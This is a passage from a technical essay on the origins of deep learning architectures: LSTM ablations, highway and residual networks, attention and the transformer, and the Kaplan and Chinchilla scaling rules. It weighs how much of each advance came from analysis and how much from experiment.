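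Other changes followed, including peepholes, which are extra connections that let the gates read the stored value directly. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) tested how much these parts matter. They took the standard version with all the later additions and made eight variants, each with a single change. For each of the nine designs, they ran 200 trials with randomly chosen settings on each of three tasks: recognising speech sounds, transcribing handwriting and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. The 5,400 runs took nearly 15 years of processor time.

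None of the eight variants was significantly better than the standard LSTM. Removing the forget gate significantly hurt results on all three tasks, as did removing the curve h applied to the stored value before output. Removing the input gate or the output gate hurt results on speech and handwriting but had no significant effect on music. Neither removing the peepholes nor tying the forget gate to the input gate, so that one gate does both jobs, made a significant difference on any task. Adding connections between the gates, which the 1997 design had included and later ones dropped, did not help and made the music results worse.

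A cell without a forget gate is close to the 1997 original, so the later addition was a real improvement. Apart from that, the experiment detected little improvement from two decades of tinkering. But none of the variants removes the self-connection, so the results cannot show how much of the LSTM's performance comes from the derived part. Each variant also made only one change to an established design, and a better cell might need several at once. Schmidhuber mentions a 2009 system from his group that automatically designed LSTM-like cells, some of which beat the standard one in certain applications. The datasets were small and did not include text, although Greff and colleagues expected some of the findings to carry over to language modelling. Several of the researchers, including Schmidhuber, worked at the laboratory that had developed the LSTM.

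The learning rate accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test results due to the settings. Anyone who compared two architectures without tuning each could easily have credited the architecture with an improvement that came from the learning rate.

### Highway Networks

Image classifiers of the time were mostly feedforward networks, which pass their input through a series of layers once and have no memory. An error signal going back through 100 layers is multiplied by a factor at each layer, much like one going back through 100 time steps. But in a feedforward network each layer has its own weights, so engineers can choose starting values that keep the factors near 1 on average. By 2015 this method worked well for moderately deep networks but not for very deep ones.

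In May 2015 Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, carried the gates of the LSTM over from time steps to layers. An ordinary layer turns its input x into H(x). A highway layer computes

y = T(x) × H(x) + (1 − T(x)) × x

where the gate T(x) lies between 0 and 1. When T is near 0, the layer copies its input and the error passes straight through. When T is near 1, it acts as an ordinary layer. They started training with T close to 0, an idea they took from the 1999 work on the forget gate.

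In *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), the longer version of the study, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber compared plain and highway networks on images of handwritten digits. They trained both kinds with 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers and about the same number of parameters per layer, and searched 100 random combinations of settings for each kind. The plain networks did very well at 10 and 20 layers and much worse beyond that. Highway networks with 50 or 100 layers did about as well as shallow ones, and at 100 layers the highway network's training loss was more than 100 times lower than the plain network's.

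The idea for the highway layer also came from analysis, but indirectly. Srivastava and colleagues borrowed a solution from recurrent networks rather than deriving one, because the feedforward problem looked like the recurrent one, though they conceded that it was perhaps "less fundamental". Their first successful experiments used a more complicated layer that closely resembled a whole LSTM cell, which they later simplified considerably.

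### ResNet and an unexpected result

In December 2015, He, Zhang and two colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced ResNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They started from the puzzling observation that adding layers to an already fairly deep network made it less accurate. The deeper networks had higher error even on their training examples, which ruled out the obvious explanation, overfitting, in which a large network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.

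He and colleagues argued that this should not happen. If 16 layers that only copy their input are added to a trained 18-layer network, the resulting 34-layer network performs exactly as well as the original. A good 34-layer solution therefore exists, but training fails to find it. They inferred that stacks of ordinary layers have trouble learning to copy their input.

Their remedy was to make copying the default. A residual block computes

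y = F(x) + x

where F stands for two or three ordinary layers and the added x travels along a skip connection. To copy its input, the block only has to push F towards zero. The layers thus learn what to add to the input, which He and colleagues called the residual.

| Network | Error at 18 layers | Error at 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With skip connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

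These are error rates on ImageNet, and the two networks in each column have the same number of parameters and need nearly the same amount of computation. With skip connections, extra depth lowered the error instead of raising it. He and colleagues then built a network with 152 layers, and a combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with an error of 3.57%. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses.

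The table also shows why the gain in compute is hard to state. At 18 layers, the skip connections reduce the error by 0.06 percentage points, so the compute-equivalent gain is close to 1. At 34 layers they reduce it by 3.5 points, and making the plain network deeper won't close the gap because its error rises with depth. A wider plain network might eventually match the residual one, but He and colleagues did not test that. The gain therefore depends strongly on depth and may have no finite value if only depth can increase.

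Comparisons with earlier networks can easily overstate the benefit of skip connections. VGG-16, a leading classifier from 2014, used 15.3 billion operations per image and had an error of 28.07%. The 34-layer ResNet used 3.6 billion and had an error of 25.03%. Most of this fourfold reduction in operations came from thinner layers. The plain 34-layer network, which has no skip connections, also used 3.6 billion operations and was nearly as accurate as VGG-16.

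Kaiming He and colleagues argued that the difficulty of training deep plain networks was "*unlikely* to be caused by vanishing gradients". Their plain networks used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and they checked that the gradients flowing backwards had healthy sizes. Training three times as long did not remove the difficulty. They conjectured that deep plain networks might learn at exponentially low rates and left the reason for later study.

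This needn't contradict the work on Highway Networks. The plain networks in the highway comparison relied only on careful starting weights, so weak gradients may well have been part of the reason they were hard to train. Kaiming He and colleagues had removed that problem and found that deep plain networks were still hard to train.

### The analysis that came afterwards

Three months later He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, did analyse the flow of gradients. If every block adds its output to an untouched copy of its input, the value at a late layer L is the value at an earlier layer l plus everything the blocks in between have added:

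x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_(l+1)) + … + F(x_(L−1))

By the chain rule, the error signal at layer l then includes the signal at layer L multiplied by 1, plus a term that goes through the weights. If each skip connection instead multiplies its input by λ, the 1 becomes λ^(L−l), the same product that Hochreiter had found in recurrent networks. With λ = 0.5 and the 54 blocks of a 110-layer ResNet, the direct signal shrinks to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of its original size.

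They tested this by replacing the skip connections of that 110-layer network and measuring its error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Each figure is the median of five runs.

| Skip connection | Test error |
|---|---|
| Plain copy | 6.61% |
| Gate on the skip connection only, starting almost fully open | 6.91% |
| Gates as in a highway layer, best starting value | 8.70% |
| Learned linear map (1×1 convolution) | 12.22% |
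| Skip connection and block both halved | 12.35% |
| Gate on the skip connection only, starting half open | 12.86% |
| Skip connection halved, block unchanged | Over 20% |
| Dropout, which randomly blanks half the signal | Over 20% |
| No skip connection | Over 20% |

The two versions that gate only the skip connection differ as the formula would lead one to expect. With a starting bias of −6, each gate passes about 99.75% of the signal, and 54 in a row pass about 87%. If the gates start half open, 54 in a row pass almost nothing. Both the gate and the linear map could have learned to copy the signal exactly, so neither lacks the capacity to match the plain skip connection. The networks that used them also had higher training error, and He and colleagues concluded that the problem was optimisation.

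A search on smaller networks could easily have picked the wrong design. In the 2015 experiments, the error at 34 layers was 24.19% with learned linear maps on every skip connection and 24.52% with maps only where the layers changed size. Choosing by score alone would have meant using maps everywhere, but Kaiming He and colleagues did not, because the gain was small and the maps used extra memory and time. At 110 layers the maps nearly doubled the error on CIFAR-10, and the team saw similar behaviour in a 101-layer network on ImageNet. A small imperfection in each block matters more in deeper networks because the blocks' factors multiply.

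The analysis came after the original skip connection, but it led to an improvement. In the 2015 design, an activation function sat on the main path after each addition, so the path did not copy its input exactly. The analysis narrowed the options, and the team chose among them by testing four rearrangements of the parts. The best one, which moved normalization and activation inside the block, lowered the error from 6.61% to 6.37% at 110 layers and from 5.93% to 5.46% at 164. Another also cleared the main path but did worse than the original, at 7.84%, because its blocks could only add positive amounts.

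### One lineage or two

In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) presents the history as a timeline of a single idea. His longer account of the 1990s already counts the self-connection of weight 1.0 as a residual connection, and says ResNet builds on the "LSTM-inspired" Highway Networks. akmaier largely accepts this sequence and credits ResNet with making the idea popular in computer vision, but adds that an idea in a technical report is not the same as a system that works at scale.

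The published papers support much of this. Srivastava and colleagues say the LSTM inspired the gates in Highway Networks. Kaiming He and colleagues cite Highway Networks both as related work and as one of two earlier studies that reported higher training error in deeper networks. So even the problem that motivated ResNet came partly from the group that had borrowed a solution to it from the LSTM.

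The papers don't show that gradient analysis led He and colleagues to the skip connection. He and colleagues describe the highway work as concurrent, base their stated reasoning on the copying argument, and reject the diagnosis on which the single lineage depends. They also cite precedents such as image encodings that store differences from a reference and multigrid methods for solving differential equations. Researchers have an incentive to stress how their work differs from a close predecessor, while Schmidhuber has an incentive to stress the similarities. These papers can't settle what the Microsoft team had in mind in the autumn of 2015.

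akmaier's description of ResNet as the special case of a highway network whose gates are all at 1 fits the most general highway equation, but not the networks that Srivastava and colleagues trained. The general equation has separate gates for the transformed input and the copied input, but they tied the two gates so that they always sum to 1. In their networks, a layer that copied its input fully added nothing to it, so none of the layers could be a residual block. The gap between 8.70% and 6.61% suggests that this difference mattered in practice.

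This dispute affects how much progress can be credited to understanding less than its intensity suggests, because on both accounts a reason came first and pointed to the particular change. If the lineage is right, that reason was a derivation. Otherwise it was a diagnosis, in which the team observed an anomaly, ruled out two explanations, worked out what the training procedure was failing to do and changed the network to make that easy. A strict judge could still give He and colleagues less credit than Hochreiter, because they knew what training failed at without knowing why.

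Theory developed after highway and residual networks cannot have contributed to their invention. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2017) shows that both architectures can be derived from the idea that successive layers refine an estimate, but both had existed since 2015.

### Why the LSTM counts for nothing in the totals

The LSTM is the clearest case of analysis leading to an architecture, but it contributes zero to the decomposition of progress in language models because Gundlach and colleagues measured every gain relative to an LSTM. Its gain over itself is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so its log share is 0% however much credit understanding deserves for it.

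Starting the count with the recurrent networks that preceded the LSTM would change this. The gain of 3,360× since the LSTM has a natural logarithm of 8.12. If the LSTM was 10 times more efficient than those earlier networks, its share would be 2.30 / (2.30 + 8.12), or 22%, and if it was 100 times more efficient, 36%. These factors are only examples, and the true one depends heavily on the task. On a problem with a gap of 1,000 steps, a plain recurrent network may never learn, in which case no finite ratio exists. On ordinary text, where nearby words carry much of the information, the gain could be modest.

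The totals include residual connections but don't isolate their contribution. In image recognition, they arrived after AlexNet, so they are included in the 44× gain that Hernandez and Brown measured. In language models, they are part of the transformer, which has a skip connection around each of its main layers, and the 352× gain for the early transformer covers all its components together. If residual connections produced a quarter of that gain on a logarithmic scale, they would account for 18% of all the progress since the LSTM, more than the Chinchilla correction. An ablation might not reveal the true fraction, since a deep transformer without skip connections could fail to train, as the ShuffleNet without batch normalization did. If transformers behave like ResNet, the measured contribution would also be close to zero for a shallow transformer and very large for a deep one.

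## The transformer

The transformer accounts for 72% of the log gain in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, so its origin affects the total more than that of any other innovation. In 2014 researchers added a mechanism called attention to recurrent translation systems, and in 2017 a team at Google created the transformer by removing the recurrent part and keeping the attention.

### The trouble with long sentences

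A neural translation system in 2014 had two parts. The encoder, a recurrent network, read the source sentence word by word and compressed it into a single list of numbers. The decoder then wrote the translation from that list, which was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, examined where this approach fails. They trained two English-to-French systems with the same kind of decoder but very different encoders. Both did fairly well on short sentences and much worse on long ones. On BLEU, which scores the overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, the recurrent system scored 21.0 on sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.9 on the whole test set. Moses, a conventional system that assembles translations from stored phrases, scored 32.0 on the 10-to-20-word sentences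 and 33.3 on the whole set. Cho and colleagues thought the most obvious explanation was that a fixed-length list lacks the capacity for a long, complicated sentence, so the network loses some of the content in keeping the rest.

Both systems used the fixed-length list, which supports this explanation. But both had also trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, so the unfamiliar lengths alone might have caused the drop.

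Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, responded in the same month. All three had worked on the earlier analysis, and they cite it as the reason for their design. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers hⱼ for every source word. Before writing word i of the translation, the decoder scores each source word, turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average:

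eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here sᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's current state, and a is a small neural network that learns to compute the scores. The weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1, and the decoder uses the average cᵢ to choose the next word. The stored material now grows with the sentence, so it no longer has to fit into one list.

| Longest training sentence | BLEU without attention | BLEU with attention |
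|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.9 | 21.5 |
| 50 words | 17.8 | 26.8 |

Training on longer sentences improved the system without attention, so unfamiliar sentence lengths were part of the problem. But the attention system trained on sentences of up to 30 words beat the plain system trained on sentences of up to 50, which the capacity explanation predicts and the unfamiliar-length explanation doesn't. The better attention system also showed no decline on sentences of 50 words or more. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of attention, since the attention system also read each sentence in both directions and had twice as many recurrent units in its encoder.

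So a diagnosis came first and pointed to the change, but it left room for other remedies. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) starts from the same weakness and proposes cutting long sentences into clauses and translating each one separately. Adding layers also helped. In *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), a deep system without attention did much better than an earlier four-layer one at nearly all lengths, though it did worse than its counterpart with attention on very long sentences. Attention did not fully solve the problem either. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), a conventional system still beat a neural one on sentences of 60 tokens or more.

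### Attention without recurrence

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, let every token draw directly on the other tokens of the same text, which they called self-attention. Three learned linear maps turn each token's list of numbers into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first one receives. For a whole text at once, the formula is

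Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key. For a single token the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the dot product of its query with every key, that is, multiply matching entries and add the results. This gives one score per token.
2. Divide each score by √d.
3. Apply the softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
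4. Average the values using these weights.

The division by √d has some theory behind it. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With the 64 entries that Vaswani and colleagues used, typical scores are around 8, and two scores that differ by 8 get weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. The softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, and its gradient nearly vanishes. Dividing by √64 reduces the ratio to 2.7. Other researchers had already found that unscaled dot products did worse than Bahdanau's scoring network when d was large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these small gradients were the reason. Hochreiter had made the same kind of argument about recurrent networks, on a much larger scale.

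A transformer layer runs several such operations in parallel, called heads, because a single average blurs information from different places. A small feedforward network then processes each token separately, and each of the two parts has a skip connection around it. Attention ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token to mark its position.

### The reasons for dropping recurrence

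Vaswani and colleagues compared layer types by three criteria. For a text of n tokens and lists of d numbers, ignoring constant factors, the comparison is:

| | Recurrent layer | Self-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | n × d² | n² × d |
| Steps that must run in sequence | n | 1 |
| Longest path between two tokens | n | 1 |

With 50 tokens and a width of 512, the recurrent layer needs about 13 million operations and the attention layer about 1.3 million. Attention loses this advantage when the text is longer than 512 tokens, but sentences in translation are rarely that long.

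The number of sequential steps matters because a recurrent network can't start on token 50 until it has finished token 49, while the chips that train it are most efficient when they do many calculations at once. Noam Shazeer, a member of the 2017 team, said in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that this was mainly what frustrated him about LSTMs. He said that when a chip multiplies one list of activations by a weight matrix, it spends 99 percent of the time reading the matrix from memory.

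The argument about paths comes from earlier work on recurrent networks. Vaswani and colleagues cite a 2001 survey of gradient flow, which Hochreiter, Bengio and Schmidhuber co-wrote, for the claim that networks learn long-range dependencies more easily when signals have a shorter way to travel. Self-attention shortens the route to a single step, whereas the LSTM had preserved the signal over a long one.

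Other groups also saw sequential computation as a problem and had built translation systems from convolutions, which combine neighbouring words. In those systems, the path between two words still grows with the distance between them. The problem was widely recognised by 2017, and self-attention was one of several answers to it.

Parallel training, one of these reasons, saves time but does not reduce the number of arithmetic operations, and Gundlach and colleagues measure the gain in operations. The compute figures in the 2017 paper don't separate saved time from saved operations. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of chips and an estimate of each chip's sustained speed, so time a chip spends waiting for data is counted as calculation. By that measure, their smaller model reached 27.3 BLEU on English to German with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Google's previous recurrent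 system reached 24.6 with seven times as much. Some of that sevenfold difference may be due to idle hardware. If we count only operations, the reasons that still apply are shorter paths and, for short texts, layers that need less computation.

### What the team settled by experiment

Vaswani and colleagues also varied their base model and measured the results on English-to-German translation.

| Model | BLEU |
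|---|---|
| Base model: 6 layers, 8 heads | 25.8 |
| 1 head | 24.9 |
| 16 heads | 25.8 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys with 16 entries instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Learned position markers instead of sines and cosines | 25.7 |
| No dropout (random blanking during training) | 24.6 |
| 2 layers | 23.7 |

The argument about blurring gives a reason to use more than one head, but only experiment could show that 8 or 16 work better than 32. The choice of position markers made almost no difference, and the team kept the sines and cosines in the hope that they would handle longer texts better. Every variant in the table uses self-attention without recurrence, so the table provides no evidence about the most important decision, which was to replace recurrence with self-attention.

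A footnote in the same paper records who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and began the effort to test it. Shazeer proposed the scaled dot product and the multiple heads. Niki Parmar "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". Shazeer later recalled that he overheard colleagues in a hallway talking about replacing LSTMs with attention, and joined in.

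Llion Jones, another member of the team, said at an NVIDIA event in 2024 that they had begun removing parts of the model to see how much worse it performed, and were surprised that it improved. According to NVIDIA's write-up, the paper's title came from the realisation that attention was the most critical component.

These accounts are reasonably consistent, although Jones was speaking seven years after the event. The team had reasons to try self-attention, but if they were surprised that removing parts helped, they hadn't foreseen how much attention could do by itself and learned it from ablations. I would therefore give understanding a credit somewhere between 0 and 1 for the transformer.

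### How the gap grows with compute

To measure the transformer's advantage, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers (1.6 to 29 million parameters) and LSTMs (1.6 to 20.5 million) on the same web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. They tuned the learning rate separately for each type of model, using trial runs with 5% of the normal data. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute, starting at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

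The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter target of 2.5.

The fitted exponents, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, explain the increase. By the formula given earlier, the gain grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so the gain grows by a factor of about 1.9 for every tenfold increase in C. The LSTM needs roughly 100 times more compute to reach the stricter target than the looser one, which should multiply the gain by about 3.6. The measured gain rises from 7.9 to 29, a factor of 3.7.

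Extending the lines gives a gain of about 77× at the compute of leading models in 2017. At the compute of leading models in 2023, the gain is 352× after the deduction for badly proportioned models. The four later refinements that Gundlach and colleagues reverted in their early-style transformer barely affect the slope, and the exponent is 0.089 without them.

### Objections to the experiment

The fit is good within the measured range, but small errors in slope cause very large errors in the estimate over the five orders of magnitude between the largest LSTM and the 2023 figure. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25% and held the other fitted constants fixed, the total gain from all innovations ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. They prefer the narrower range given earlier, which keeps the curve tied to a measured loss. That seems right, because the slope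 changes behind the wide range also alter predictions where they have data.

A good fit to the small models doesn't show that the same trend would hold for larger ones. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the largest LSTM has about 19.3 million parameters in its token embedding table and 1.2 million in its recurrent layer. The largest transformer has about 16 million parameters outside its table. A large LSTM would have a much smaller share of its parameters in the table, and its loss might well fall at a different rate.

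Some of the difference in slope could come from depth, which skip connections make usable, rather than from attention. The transformers got deeper as they got wider, up to 16 layers, while the LSTM had a single layer at every size. Gundlach and colleagues had evidence for this choice, since a two-layer LSTM did worse at every size they tried and had a shallower slope. But large recurrent translation systems used four layers or more, and nobody would have spent a 2023 budget on one extremely wide layer.

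Tuning may matter just as much. Gundlach and colleagues say that a better search over settings could narrow the gap or change the slopes, and that they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. In one of their checks, a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout that earlier researchers recommended and 5.9 without it. On their fitted LSTM curve, an improvement of that size takes about eight times the compute, which is as large as the whole gap at the looser target. They also cut off the LSTM's error signals after 32 steps, a quarter of the length of a sequence. But a handicap that stays the same at every model size would inflate the gap without changing the slope, so the growth of the gap is in doubt only if the LSTM's settings got worse as the model got larger.

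Independent evidence on the slope is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech by Droppo and Elibol, who also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs. They also cite studies from 2017 and 2022 in which changing the architecture hardly affected the exponent.

### Long context and modern recurrent networks

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM may come from better use of long contexts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained both on the same text with a context of 1,024 tokens and compared models with equal numbers of parameters, not counting the token table. The LSTMs matched the transformers on tokens near the start of the context but did worse on later ones, as one would expect from the argument about path length. This suggests that the 128-token sequences in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment may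 understate what transformers gain from long texts. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the loss falls more steeply along the context in larger models, which they took as a sign that these models recognise patterns more quickly. If LSTMs lack this ability, the gap should widen with size.

Recent work makes it harder to credit attention alone. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose cells can train in parallel. The comparison covered 672 training runs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, more than the 2023 budget in the extrapolation above. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute. They suggest that this is because models of the same size reach about the same loss when each has the best amount of data for its compute, and the xLSTM's recurrent step takes less compute,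 so the same budget can train a larger model.

Hochreiter and other developers of xLSTM ran this study, comparing xLSTM with a standard dense transformer in the style of Llama 2. They measured only loss. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that recurrence itself causes poor scaling. The xLSTM shares much with the transformer, including alternating feedforward layers, and those shared parts may account for a good deal of the 352×.

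Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, stayed closer to the original LSTM. They treated all the steps of a sequence as one large system of equations and solved it with Newton's method, which improves a guess by repeatedly solving a linear approximation. Three rounds were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than going through the sequence step by step. This let the Apple team train modified LSTMs with 7 billion parameters. They report a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) comparable to that of transformers of similar size. The lines fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply that an LSTM's perplexity would be about 1.7 times the transformer's at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The comparison is loose because Danieli and colleagues changed the cells and matched models by size instead of compute, but it gives reason to doubt that the line for the old LSTM describes recurrent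 networks in general.

The historical gain of 352× still stands, because laboratories in 2017 had neither xLSTM nor a fast way to train the old cells. But if a recurrent network scales well once it trains in parallel inside a deep stack of layers, the 2014 diagnosis of the fixed-length list explains less of that gain than it seems to.

### Whether anyone saw the steeper scaling coming

Nobody appears to have predicted the difference in slope before someone measured it. The 2017 paper's path argument implies an advantage that grows with the distance between words, and its argument about parallel steps implies faster training, but Vaswani and colleagues did not claim that the compute saving would grow with the budget. The 2017 study of exponents that Gundlach and colleagues cite would, if anything, have suggested the opposite. In 2025, Sanderson and colleagues proposed that the move from LSTMs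 to transformers in language models might produce a saving that grows with the budget, and Gundlach and colleagues then tested this.

On a logarithmic scale, the 77× gain at 2017 budgets is about three quarters of the 352×. The designers could see at least some of that benefit in their own results. The remaining quarter came as budgets grew, and nobody had given a reason to expect it. That quarter counts as understanding if a diagnosis gets credit for everything that followed from it, but not if it gets credit only for what the reasoning predicted.

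## Kaplan to Chinchilla: how much data to use per parameter

A change in how developers divide their computing budget accounts for 16% of the log gain, the second-largest share in the reconstruction. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020 a team led by researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins published a rule for the best division, and in 2022 a team at DeepMind published a very different one.

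### The best split of a fixed budget

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C of about 6ND, so for a fixed C, doubling the number of parameters halves the number of tokens the model can be trained on. A model that is too small can't capture all the patterns in its training text, and one that is too large uses up the compute before it has learned much. A model size between these extremes gives the lowest loss.

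The formula that most researchers use for this trade-off is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. Researchers fit all five constants to the results of many training runs. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and raises the third. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

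α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

so at the best split, a slightly larger model would lower the second term by exactly as much as it raised the third. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

with a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

The two exponents add up to 1. If α equals β, both exponents are one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget. The two teams disagreed about a, the exponent for model size. If a is larger than one half, the model should grow faster than the data as the budget increases.

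### Two studies and two rules

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion. This count excludes the embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) because the trends looked cleaner without them. Most runs used the same 250,000-step schedule, in which the learning rate rose for the first 3,000 steps (the warmup) and then fell slowly. After adjusting for their fixed batch size, the amount of text per training step, they concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, where C is the training compute. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.4 times larger and trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

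For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run and estimated the exponent *a* in three ways.

| Method | How it finds the best size | a |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | Train each size for four different lengths, then find the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute | 0.50 |
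| Equal-compute curves | At each of nine budgets, train many sizes, fit a parabola to the losses and take its lowest point | 0.49 |
| Fitted formula | Fit the loss formula to all the runs and calculate a from α and β | 0.46 |

According to all three, model size and data should grow at about the same rate. In practice, this became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. By the new estimates, the best model for that amount of compute had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. Because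 it had a quarter as many parameters, it also took much less compute to run.

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the new rule, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and stored its weights at higher precision during training. In a test with a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes clearly helped on their own. A smaller comparison is cleaner because both models used 10²¹ FLOP and the same training settings. The model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to the new recommendation, ended with a lower loss than the one with 4.74 billion, close to the old recommendation.

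### One budget under both rules

The table splits Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP between parameters and data according to each rule, and gives the loss that the formula predicts with the constants from the 2022 study (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28). For the Kaplan rule, it uses the version that Gundlach and colleagues derived for total compute.

| Split | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
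|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 | 2.05 |
| Gopher as trained | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 1.99 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 69 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.94 |

Under the Kaplan split, the lack of text contributes 0.32 to the loss and the model's limited size only 0.04, so making the model even larger would barely reduce the loss. A model with the best split could reach the same loss of 2.05 with about a fourteenth of the compute, even though the differences in loss look small.

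### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate. In the 2020 study, a loss recorded early in a long run came from a model whose learning rate had barely begun to fall, which made short training look worse than it was. However, two studies from June 2024 found that this effect explains little of the disagreement.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one suspected fault at a time. It analysed more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters.

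| Setup | a, first collection | a, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' figure was 0.88 before they adjusted for batch size. The largest correction is to count the compute used by the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

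The warmup was also a problem for small models. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, which at small compute budgets was often more than the best amount of training. Small models therefore had to be trained on extra text just to complete the warmup. As budgets grew, the best amount of text appeared to rise very little, so it seemed that nearly all the extra compute should go into a larger model.

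Matching the decay to each run, as the 2022 explanation suggested, changed a by only 0.03. The runs in the last row used no decay, and their result still agrees with the Chinchilla rule. For those runs, Porian and colleagues fitted formulas for the best learning rate and batch size at each model size. Others have approached that problem through theory.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found the main fault almost entirely by calculation. Embeddings make up about half of a model with 10 million other parameters and most of a smaller one, so when a tiny model grows, its size without embeddings rises much faster than its full size. Pearce and Song took the loss formula from the Chinchilla study, removed the embeddings from the parameter count, and calculated that the exponent would have appeared to be 0.74 to 0.78 over the range of sizes in the 2020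 study. They then trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs both ways. Counting all parameters gave 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

Unlike the other study, Pearce and Song's did not examine the warmup, but both found that counting was the biggest fault and that the decay schedule mattered little. All these faults matter less as models grow, so they especially affected a study of small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still gives the older kind of explanation, the use of early results from unfinished runs.

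### Faults and revisions in the second rule

The Chinchilla study was also flawed. With its published constants, the fitted formula recommends 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens for Gopher's budget, or 59 tokens per parameter, which is hard to reconcile with the study's other two methods. The formula's stated range for the exponent a was also strangely narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455, compared with 0.462 to 0.534 from the equal-compute method.

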